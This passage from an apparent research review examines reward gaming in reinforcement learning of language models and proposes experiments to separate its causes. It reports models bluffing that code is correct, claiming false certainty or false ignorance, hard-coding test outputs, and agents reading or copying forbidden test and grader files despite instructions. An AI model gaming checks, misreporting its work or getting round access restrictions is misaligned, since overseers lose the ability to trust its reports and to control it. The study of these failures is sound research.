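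On a medical task in that comparison, the list-trained model's first answer was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to give one diagnosis and asked for one. But the single-answer model also dropped to 42% when Puri and colleagues asked it for three diagnoses, so the request for a list, rather than the reward, seems to have lowered accuracy. A list can be useful to a doctor who wants to know the alternatives. It becomes gaming only if the developers wanted one answer and the checker didn't require it.

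Rubrics, like programs, can reward coverage. The rubric rewards in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had this flaw, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes the same remedy for rubrics, combining recall with precision.

### Confidence when only correctness counts

Because guessing raises expected reward whenever p exceeds zero, we can predict that models will guess, but not how much confidence they will state. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average, the *calibration error*, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

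Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the only reward was for a correct answer. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets:

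| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness became better calibrated on the familiar task and worse calibrated elsewhere. Its calibration error was 0.37 on the familiar task and 0.46 on the other datasets, exactly matching its error rates, as would happen if it always claimed to be 100% sure. Its stated confidence also did no better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. So the model had apparently become certain of nearly everything, and its calibration improved on the familiar task only because it was right more often.

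A second model, trained on math problems, showed the same pattern. Its calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on math and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects.

This overconfidence can be called reward gaming only with qualification. During training the model gave only its reasoning and an answer. Damani and colleagues asked for its confidence only later, during evaluation. Claiming certainty therefore never earned reward, but guessing did, and the certainty may have been a side effect of the guessing.

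The repair kept the signal programmatic. The model now also states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, claiming 100% earns −0.2 on average, while claiming 40% earns 0.16. For a calibrated model the average is p², so the most likely answer still earns the most. As the table shows, calibration error on the familiar task fell to 0.03 at almost no cost in accuracy. Merely prompting the model trained on correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

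The correctness term has to stay in the formula. Damani and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on calibration, a model can get the maximum by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

The incentive to guess may also affect how models reach their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines how models solve science benchmarks, conjectures that they learn to try candidate answers instead of deriving one, because matching the final answer always beats giving up. This would be hedging within the reasoning, since the model considers many candidates but submits only one. The paper doesn't claim to show that training causes this behavior.

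### Claims that a checker cannot disprove

For some questions, a program can confirm one answer but not another. If a model says that a piece of code has a bug and supplies an input on which the code fails, a test can confirm the claim. But no set of tests can prove a claim that the code is correct. A checker that rewards this claim whenever its tests find no bug will sometimes reward a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. Their reward pays b for the verdict "correct", r for the verdict "buggy" with a working counterexample, and nothing for a failed one. (They could have run hidden tests on the code but chose not to, so that every buggy program would stand for one whose bug the tests miss.) If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average,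 while a bluff always earns b. When a GRPO group contains both, training reinforces the attempts if pr is larger than b and the bluffs if it is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr/b > 1

This is the earlier rule for abstaining, except that bluffing now earns the guaranteed reward. For one code model, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so r had to exceed 0.41. Before training, the model flagged 66% of buggy programs. Training with r at 0.39, just below the threshold, reduced this to zero by step 20, while with r at 0.82 the model flagged 74% at step 100.

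Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. To claim that it doesn't follow, the model had to list everything that does, and a program checked the list. The model also received a reward of b for claiming without proof that the statement follows, so this claim was the bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a control called the lottery. The lottery gives the honest verdict a reward of r with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list is valid. The two rewards have the same average at the start of training. They differ only in that the real checker's average reward rises as the model gets better at the task.

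At a pr/b of 0.95, where bluffing initially earned slightly more reward, this difference determined whether honesty recovered. Honest verdicts became rarer at first under both rewards. In four runs with the checker, they fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. In all four lottery runs, they ended at 1% or less. The model's success rate started at 0.77 and needed to pass 0.81 for honesty to earn more than bluffing at these payoffs. With the checker, it reached about 0.87.

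Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before bluffs crowd out the attempts it learns from. It can win only in a narrow range below 1. One of two runs recovered at 0.93, and none did at 0.80. On harder puzzles, none of three runs at 0.92 recovered enough to count as honest. They still ended at 20% to 47%, while the matching lottery runs ended near zero.

The collapsed models kept at least some ability to tell the two cases apart, which supports calling their behavior "bluffing". Before training the model on the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. In all ten models that later collapsed, the classifier's scores still ranked one kind of puzzle above the other almost perfectly, although most of the scores had shifted toward the false answer.

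No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, across seven combinations of model and task. At 1.25, however, the first code model stopped flagging bugs altogether by step 30, and its flagging rate had recovered only to 39% by step 100. The training set also includes correct programs, and learning to answer "correct" on those initially made the model give the same answer on buggy programs.

Rewarding honesty too heavily caused the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 3, two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. These false alarms earned no reward, but they became more common because the large reward for finding real bugs made the models more likely to call every program buggy.

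In the abstention experiment, saying "I don't know" gave a guaranteed reward, and bluffing meant saying it about a problem the model could solve. A small model trained on grade-school math, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. It started out 70% accurate, and at that accuracy answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty λ is 2.34. At a quarter of this threshold, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy had risen above the 75% at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

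A statement of uncertainty can therefore be a way to game the reward, just as a confident guess can. The more familiar problem is that models abstain too little. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable math problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals.

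### Gradual effects and small exploits

Listing extra items is usually soft gaming, because the number of boxes or reasons rises gradually while the model still attempts the task. The chemistry model that made 18 calls and never answered drifted in the same way, but it ended up abandoning its task. It resembles the models that listed labels instead of stating a rule, which was hard gaming of a program from the start.

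A bluff is better described as a small discrete exploit. An answer either contains a bluff or doesn't, and a model that bluffs skips the work of finding a counterexample. The exploit is small because it earns less reward than honest success, 77% as much as a valid counterexample in the code run that collapsed at 0.95. False claims of ignorance fit the same description. Guessing is soft gaming, if it is gaming at all, because the model does attempt the question. Most programs that pass weak tests by mistake are also real attempts.

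These cases give the signal-type explanation some support. All of the measured cases happened when a program computed the reward, and several took 100 steps or fewer, as the explanation predicts for a program with a loophole under weak optimization. But much of the gaming was soft, which the explanation associates with learned signals. Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison of payoffs would also apply unchanged to an LLM judge that gave credit for claims it couldn't verify. And every fix described above kept the program and changed what it rewarded.

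The best evidence for the optimization-strength explanation comes from the object-detection runs, in which outputs grew most without a KL penalty. The bluffing runs fit it less well. More training eliminated honesty at a ratio of 0.80 and restored it at 0.95, with the same kind of checker and the same optimizer. One of the runs at 0.95 was 6% honest at step 80 and 81% honest at step 120, so a developer who stopped it at step 80 to avoid over-optimization would have kept the less honest model.

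The order of training also mattered. When Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut the payoff to the 0.95 level, it stayed at least 89% honest for the next 100 steps. By then, its higher success rate had made honest attempts worth more than bluffs even at the lower payoff.

Search played little part in these behaviors. The code model already missed about a third of buggy programs before training, so its samples contained bluffs from the first step and training didn't have to discover them. For a behavior this common, the relative payoffs mattered more than the number of samples.

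## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Most experiments on reward gaming vary either the type of signal or the amount of optimization. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary both in one study, with the same tasks, the same starting model and a gold-standard check not used in training.

### The central test

These experiments could use the 950 programming problems that Deng and colleagues paired with a check that runs only the examples in the prompt. Dozens of hidden tests per problem showed whether a program solved the problem or hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding works on every problem and doesn't require access to the grader, so a learned reward signal could have the same loophole. The original prompt asked for "the most minimalist" code, which arguably invites a shortcut, so a neutral prompt would be fairer.

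Half of the runs would train against this check. The other half would train against a learned reward model fitted to preferences between pairs of solutions. Each half would include weakly and strongly optimized runs:

| Setting | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 200 | 1,200 |
| Prompts per update | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per prompt | 16 | 64 |
| KL penalty | Yes, with a weight chosen in a pilot | None |
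| Upper clipping limit | 0.2 | 0.28 |

A weak run would produce about 51,000 answers, as many as Wong and colleagues' model wrote, and a strong run about 1.2 million. The strong runs need to be this long because the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges changed most between steps 700 and 1,000. The pilot is needed because KL weights of up to 0.1 made little difference in that study.

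If the strong runs show more gaming, follow-up runs could return one setting at a time to its weak value to find out which setting matters. Testing the number of updates needs no extra runs if the learning rate stays constant, because the checkpoint at update 200 of a strong run shows what a shorter run would have produced.

Each of the four cells needs at least ten runs with different random seeds. Every ten updates, the policy would answer 100 held-out problems twice, as Lyu and colleagues did. Every run should continue to its planned end, whatever happens to the reward or the gaming rate. Wu and Tang's models stopped hacking and later resumed, and some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models recovered after bluffing almost all the time. Stopping early would have hidden both reversals. If a run never reaches onset, the analysis should record "no onset by update 1,200". Deng and colleagues recorded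 the last step as the onset in such cases. That is good enough for ranking recipes, but it makes the average onset depend on the length of the runs.

Ten of their runs in this environment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, took about 740 GPU-hours for 4,000 steps. If compute grows in proportion to the number of answers, the forty runs of the central test would take about 18,500 GPU-hours, twice as many as all 325 of their runs combined. That much compute is expensive for a university but not for a large developer.

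The next table shows invented results. Each percentage is the average share of final answers that show hard gaming, and the effects are in percentage points. The signal effect is the average difference between the program and the learned signal, and the optimization effect is the average difference between strong and weak runs. The interaction is the increase from strong optimization under the program minus the increase under the learned signal.

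| Hypothetical pattern | Learned, weak | Learned, strong | Program, weak | Program, strong | Signal effect | Optimization effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal type matters | 2% | 4% | 40% | 42% | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimization matters | 2% | 40% | 4% | 42% | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 2% | 4% | 4% | 60% | 29 | 29 | 54 |

In the last row, both average effects are 29 points, although neither factor has much effect without the other. Someone who reported only the averages would conclude that each factor contributes on its own, so experimenters need to publish the result for each of the four cells.

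The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the four rates, in the same order, were 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%. The interaction would be 8.1 points, even though each factor multiplies the rate by ten at both levels of the other. The exposure account, in which the factors multiply, predicts roughly this pattern for early discovery. The experimenters should therefore state before training whether they expect the effects to add or to multiply.

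### Changing the form of a signal without changing its errors

A test suite and a preference model differ in form and in the mistakes they make. If the central test found an effect of signal type, either difference could have caused it. One way to separate them is to train a reward model to reproduce the test suite's results, including the wrong ones.

The experimenters would collect answers from the starting policy and from pilot runs that had already learned to hard-code outputs. They would label each answer with the program's verdict, not the gold verdict, and train a network to predict that label from the problem and the code, without running the code. A cutoff would turn the network's prediction into a pass or a fail. This learned signal would have the same pass-or-fail format as the program's and, if the network predicts the program's verdicts well, the same errors.

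Overall agreement with the program is a poor measure of how good the copy is. Suppose the program accepts 100 hard-coded answers in a test set of 10,000. A copy that rejects those 100 and matches the program on the rest has 99% agreement, but it has closed the only loophole that matters. The experimenters should therefore measure agreement separately for correct programs, honest programs with undetected bugs, hard-coded outputs and programs that fail. They should also submit nonsense, such as a lone "{", because the network might accept strings that no checking program would.

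Matching the error rates isn't enough either. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, its average reward is

f + (1 − f − m) × c

where f is the false-positive rate, m is the share of correct answers that the check rejects, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Random and repeated errors can have the same f and m, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often it occurs. The copy has to make the *same* errors on the same answers.

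The copy's scores may stop matching the original program's during training, as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a stronger one. To detect such a mismatch, the original program should also score every answer in the copy's runs, without affecting the reward. The two scores would then show whether each rewarded wrong answer comes from an error already in the program or from one that only the copy makes.

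| Result when training against the copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Hard gaming through inherited errors, about as often as with the program | The errors caused it, and the program's form didn't matter |
| Little hard gaming, although the copy still accepts hard-coded outputs | Form matters even when the errors are the same |
| Hard gaming through new errors | The learned signal has sharp loopholes of its own |

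The reverse swap applies the earlier threshold test for graded judges to a frozen preference model. Answers that score above a fixed pass mark earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. In it, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that a policy can learn to exploit those differences. To show how uncertain a score is, their method scores the answer several times with random parts of the reward model switched off. It then groups answers whose scores are probably equivalent and gives every answer in a group the same reward.

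One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the raw and the grouped scores of four reward models, with two KL weights and three seeds per combination. Grouping clearly improved 10 of 24 comparisons and clearly worsened none. For one reward model, GRM, it raised accuracy on a math benchmark from 39.5% to 45.9% under the weak KL penalty, but only from 48.5% to 49.0% under the strong one. The effect of grouping therefore depended on the strength of optimization, even though the raw and grouped scores came from the same learned reward model.

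In another experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers, 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on its raw scores hedged increasingly often and got worse at the task. Grouping the scores reduced both problems, so coarser rewards led to less soft gaming. However, the study measured only accuracy and hedging, not sharp exploits. Its groups also depend on which answers appear together, so no fixed score counts as a pass.

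A pass mark also changes the errors in the reward signal. When Viswanathan and colleagues split the answers to each prompt at the median score, one reward model's accuracy in ranking good answers above bad ones fell from 99.2% to 67.6%. Most of the drop probably came from ties. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 experiment on drawing boxes around objects, in which a model rewarded for any overlap above 0.5 reached an overlap of 0.75 on only 30% of images, compared with about 63% for a model rewarded according to its exact overlap. Worse results after adding a pass mark may therefore come from lost information rather than gaming.

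The pass mark also affects the strength of each update, because a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. A sensible pass mark would therefore make the starting policy pass as often as it does under the test suite.

### Swapping the training recipes

A more direct way to test whether RLHF would have produced hard gaming if developers had trained harder is to combine each era's training recipe with the other era's reward signal. One set of runs would train against an older preference model using a reasoning recipe, with many samples and no KL penalty. Another would train against unit tests using a short RLHF recipe with a KL penalty. Both sets must start from the same modern model, or differences in capability would confound the comparison.

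The signal-type explanation predicts flattery and padding from the preference model and exploits from the unit tests, even with the restrained recipe. The optimization-strength explanation predicts the reverse. An older preference model was probably never trained on thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the experimenters should have it score only the final answer. Before training, they could define "nearly full reward" as the score that the best 1% of good honest answers reach.

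Some of Viswanathan and colleagues' runs on raw scores already came close to this kind of failure. With the reward model ArmoRM and the weaker KL penalty, average accuracy on the math benchmark fell from 47.2% before training to 19.1%, and it varied greatly between seeds. In some failed runs, the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. This may only be confusion about the format, but if ArmoRM gave such answers high scores, it would be hard gaming of a traditional reward model.

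In the runs on unit tests, a low rate of gaming may mean only that the policy learned little. Li and colleagues trained a tiny multiplication model with a check that accepted some wrong answers. A heavy KL penalty kept the share of wrong answers among accepted ones at its starting level, but training without the penalty would have lowered that share by about 10 percentage points. The penalty also cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The experimenters therefore have to report both how much the policy improved and how often it cheated.

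The experiments also need a control for the training recipe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides one for coding agents. It trained each of two models twice with the same recipe, once on ordinary coding tasks and once on tasks with deliberate loopholes. It then tested them on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of problems, the first model cheated 52% of the time after training on the hackable tasks and 0.5% after training on the ordinary ones. The second cheated 13% and 6.4% of the time. On another set, ordinary training lowered cheating below its initial rate. The recipe alone did not cause much hacking at that optimization strength.

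### Equal exposure and equal access

Soft gaming may be common under preference models because starting policies already flatter people and write at length, while few of them tamper with tests. An experiment could remove this difference by fine-tuning a policy to show one soft and one hard pattern equally often, such as a sentence praising its own solution and a hard-coded output. Each pattern should also raise the average reward by the same amount. If each appears in 1% of the 256 answers in an update and adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, it adds an average total of 1.28 points per update.

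A program can reward self-praise with a simple text search, and training can make a learned judge reward it too, so soft and hard patterns can both appear under either signal. If hard patterns still spread faster under the program, that would support the signal-type explanation. If the two patterns spread at similar rates under both signals, differences in exposure would explain much of the historical contrast.

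Adding a flaw to a judge doesn't always lead to gaming. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added preferences for certain words, formats, tones or self-praise to a judge, in eight combinations of dataset and preference. Two combinations never led to gaming, and the paper suggests that the policy seldom produced the preferred behavior. Fine-tuning the policy to produce the behavior more often solves this problem but changes the policy in other ways. Moya and colleagues point out that a different mix of examples also changes how later updates affect the model. The runs rewarded by the program and those rewarded by the judge must therefore start from the same fine-tuned copy.

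A separate experiment should test the effect of giving the policy write access to its grader. The same policy would solve the same problems twice with the same tests, once where it can overwrite the tests and once where they run in a separate environment. Wong and colleagues' control made roughly this comparison with a program as the grader. The comparison is still needed for a learned judge whose written instructions are in a file that the policy can edit. If policies edit those instructions as readily as they overwrite tests, this gaming depends on write access rather than the type of grader.

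Some evidence suggests that models would use such access. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play games against each other and gave them a file whose contents went into the opponent's input. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the file in 31.4% of its runs, but the average across twelve models was 3.8%. The study tested models that were already trained, so it shows that some will tamper with another model's input, but not what training against a judge would reinforce.

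The experimenters have to enforce the restriction technically, because telling a model not to touch something isn't enough. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 15.9% to zero as the instructions became stricter. But GLM-5.2, told not to read the files in a folder that held the tests and solution, reasoned that it could still run them. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the grader's input file out of the folder.

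A similar gap invalidated a comparison in *Kepler* (2026), which tested how much a set of tools helped agents play puzzle games. *Kepler* removed the tools from the control group's workspaces, but the files were still elsewhere on the disk, and all six control agents found and used them. The paper withdrew its claim that the tools made almost no difference. An access experiment should therefore automatically check that the policy can't open the forbidden files.

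The central test should use a loss that weights every token equally. The original GRPO loss divides each answer's loss by its length, which can lengthen wrong answers even when nothing rewards length. A few extra runs could restore that division under both reward signals. If length grows similarly under both, the loss is responsible. If it grows only under the preference model, that model probably rewards length. These runs can't be very small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained models of about 1 billion parameters for 80 steps and found that GRPO variants differed no more than repeated runs of the same variant.

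### Measuring sharpness without relying on readers

If people label gaming by hand, programs may look worse only because a deleted test file is easier to notice than an unsupported claim. Four measures avoid this bias by applying the gold check to every answer, not just the suspicious ones.

The *proxy-gold gap* is the difference between the training score and the gold score. A gap that grows during a run while the gold score falls is much better evidence of gaming than the size of the gap alone. Zhang's weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but held-out performance hardly suffered. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on an outdated policy, the check scored answers 0.31 too low, yet the model improved as much as it did with a perfect check. For a reward model without a maximum, the scores first have to be converted to a common scale, such as their rank among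 the starting policy's answers.

The *share of reward given to wrong outputs* is easy to calculate for a pass-or-fail check. For graded scores, the experimenters can add up the positive advantages in each group and calculate the fraction that went to answers failing the gold check. This method works for both kinds of signal because the advantage determines what GRPO reinforces.

*Concentration* shows whether the rewarded errors share a method. If the methods account for shares s₁, s₂ and so on of these errors, the effective number of methods is

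1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The 55 different wrong programs in Zhang's largest group would count as 55 methods. If one trick made up 80% of the errors and twenty others 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.6. Hard-coded outputs look different on every problem, so the experiment has to group answers by what they do rather than by their text. Deng and colleagues counted a program as hard-coded if it passed every example in the prompt and none of the other tests. This rule needs no human judgment, but it misses programs that hard-code some cases and solve others.

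*Abruptness* can be measured as the number of updates a pattern takes to grow from 10% to 90% of answers. If each update raises the pattern's log-odds by a constant g, this takes about 4.4/g updates. Abruptness has to be measured separately for each run, because averaging runs that jump suddenly at different times produces a smooth curve.

A run should count as hard gaming only if the errors are concentrated in a few methods, earn nearly full reward and have almost no value according to the gold check. A sudden change in behavior isn't enough, because a compliment at the start of an answer can spread just as fast as an exploit.

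The gold check can be wrong too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had language models write extra tests to close loopholes, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct solution. A judge that assessed whether the new tests blocked an exploit was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that running the code could settle. Experimenters therefore have to run every hidden test on a known correct solution first. People should also review a random sample of answers without knowing which signal trained the policy. Lyu and colleagues did such a blind check on 200 answers, and the results matched their gold checker's on 195.

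Even an accurate combined score can hide gaming. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access-control policies, the model that had learned to pad its answers had the highest F1 score, 0.779. It named nearly every feature, which happened to suit those policies, but its precision tied for the lowest. So the separate parts of a gold score are worth publishing.

### What could mislead the experimenters

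KL divergence isn't comparable between short and long answers. Many implementations estimate the KL penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If each token contributes 0.01, the total is 2 for a 200-token answer and 20 for a 2,000-token answer, so the same weight penalizes the longer answer ten times as much. Averaging over tokens instead can hide a rare exploit, since adding 3.5 at one point in a 2,000-token answer raises the average by less than 0.002. Experimenters should therefore use the same number of updates and samples for runs with different signals, and report KL divergence both per answer and per token.

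Two runs with the same number of updates can differ in how much they train the model, because a pass-or-fail check leaves more groups without a usable signal than a graded reward model does. Researchers therefore have to report both the number of updates and the share of groups that produced a usable signal.

Tasks and tools also usually differ between reward signals. In the central test, both signals grade the same code from a policy without tools. This makes the comparison fair, but we can learn little from it about agents, so the access experiment should give the policy tools under both signals.

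Many current models have been exposed to test cheating before an experiment begins. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, trained from it with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B because these models predate the routine use of verifiable rewards. Cleaning the fine-tuning data also helps. *Countdown-Code* removed the hacked examples before running the same reinforcement learning, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. It is hard to remove what a model learned about reward hacking in pre-training, so an experimenter should use at least two starting models and measure how often each one cheats before training.

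Older and smaller models have the opposite weakness, because they may never find an exploit that a frontier model would. In Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments, one flawed check lowered true reward by only 0.017 for a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, but by 0.087 after more preliminary fine-tuning. Each cell of the central test should include a few runs with an easy exploit. If the policy misses even that one, its failure to find harder ones shows only that it didn't search well enough.

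Three or five runs per cell are too few to reliably distinguish a real difference from chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which only five of ten runs collapsed. If each run in a cell has a 20% chance of leading to hard gaming, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will show it, and an 11% chance that none of ten will. With three runs per cell, even the most extreme result, three against none, has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact test. With ten runs per cell, five against none gives 0.03, while six against one is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

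Interactions are even harder to detect. The standard error of the interaction, as defined for the invented results, is twice that of either average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs. The pattern in which both factors are necessary is easier to detect because its interaction is nearly twice as large as the average effects.

Deng and colleagues' simulator could help plan the runs. Fitted to ten runs of a much smaller model, it predicted the typical onset with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the target recipe. It can't replace the planned runs, because it was fitted to programmatic rewards and a learned signal may behave differently.

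### Which combinations researchers have already tested

No experiment published by early December 2026 seems to cross a program and a learned signal with weak and strong optimization on the same tasks. None of the 16 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's main comparison is described as doing so. Several studies fill part of the design:

| Comparison | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
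| Program and learned verifier, strong optimization | Huang and colleagues, on math | Weakly optimized runs; tasks in which code runs |
| Program and LLM judge, short training | Arunkumar and colleagues | Strongly optimized runs; more than one run with the judge |
| Raw and grouped scores, two KL weights | Viswanathan and colleagues | A program; a fixed pass mark; a measure of sharp exploits |
| Amount of preference data and KL distance | Aouad and colleagues | A program; a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
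| KL weights with a leaky check | Li and colleagues | A learned signal; a language model of normal size |
| Reward model without a KL penalty | Gao and colleagues | Long modern runs, with people reading the answers |
| With and without write access | Wong and colleagues | A judge whose instructions the policy can edit |
| Reward model that copies a test suite's errors | None | The whole experiment |

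Arunkumar and colleagues also found a hint of an interaction between the reward signal and the optimizer. With a check that misread each feature 15% of the time, true reward ended at 0.678 when they limited the size of each update and at 0.083 when they didn't. However, training without the limit was unstable in general, so the collapse may have had little to do with gaming.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies gradient regularization with both human-feedback and verifiable rewards, using a variant of GRPO. The same algorithm can therefore train on both types of reward, as the central test requires. But comparing training with and without gradient regularization doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type.

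Of the missing experiments, the copied test suite would probably need the least compute. Deng and colleagues have already done ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model against the program that checks only the examples. Ten more runs with the same recipe and a learned copy of that program would take about another 740 GPU-hours, plus the compute to train and run the copy.
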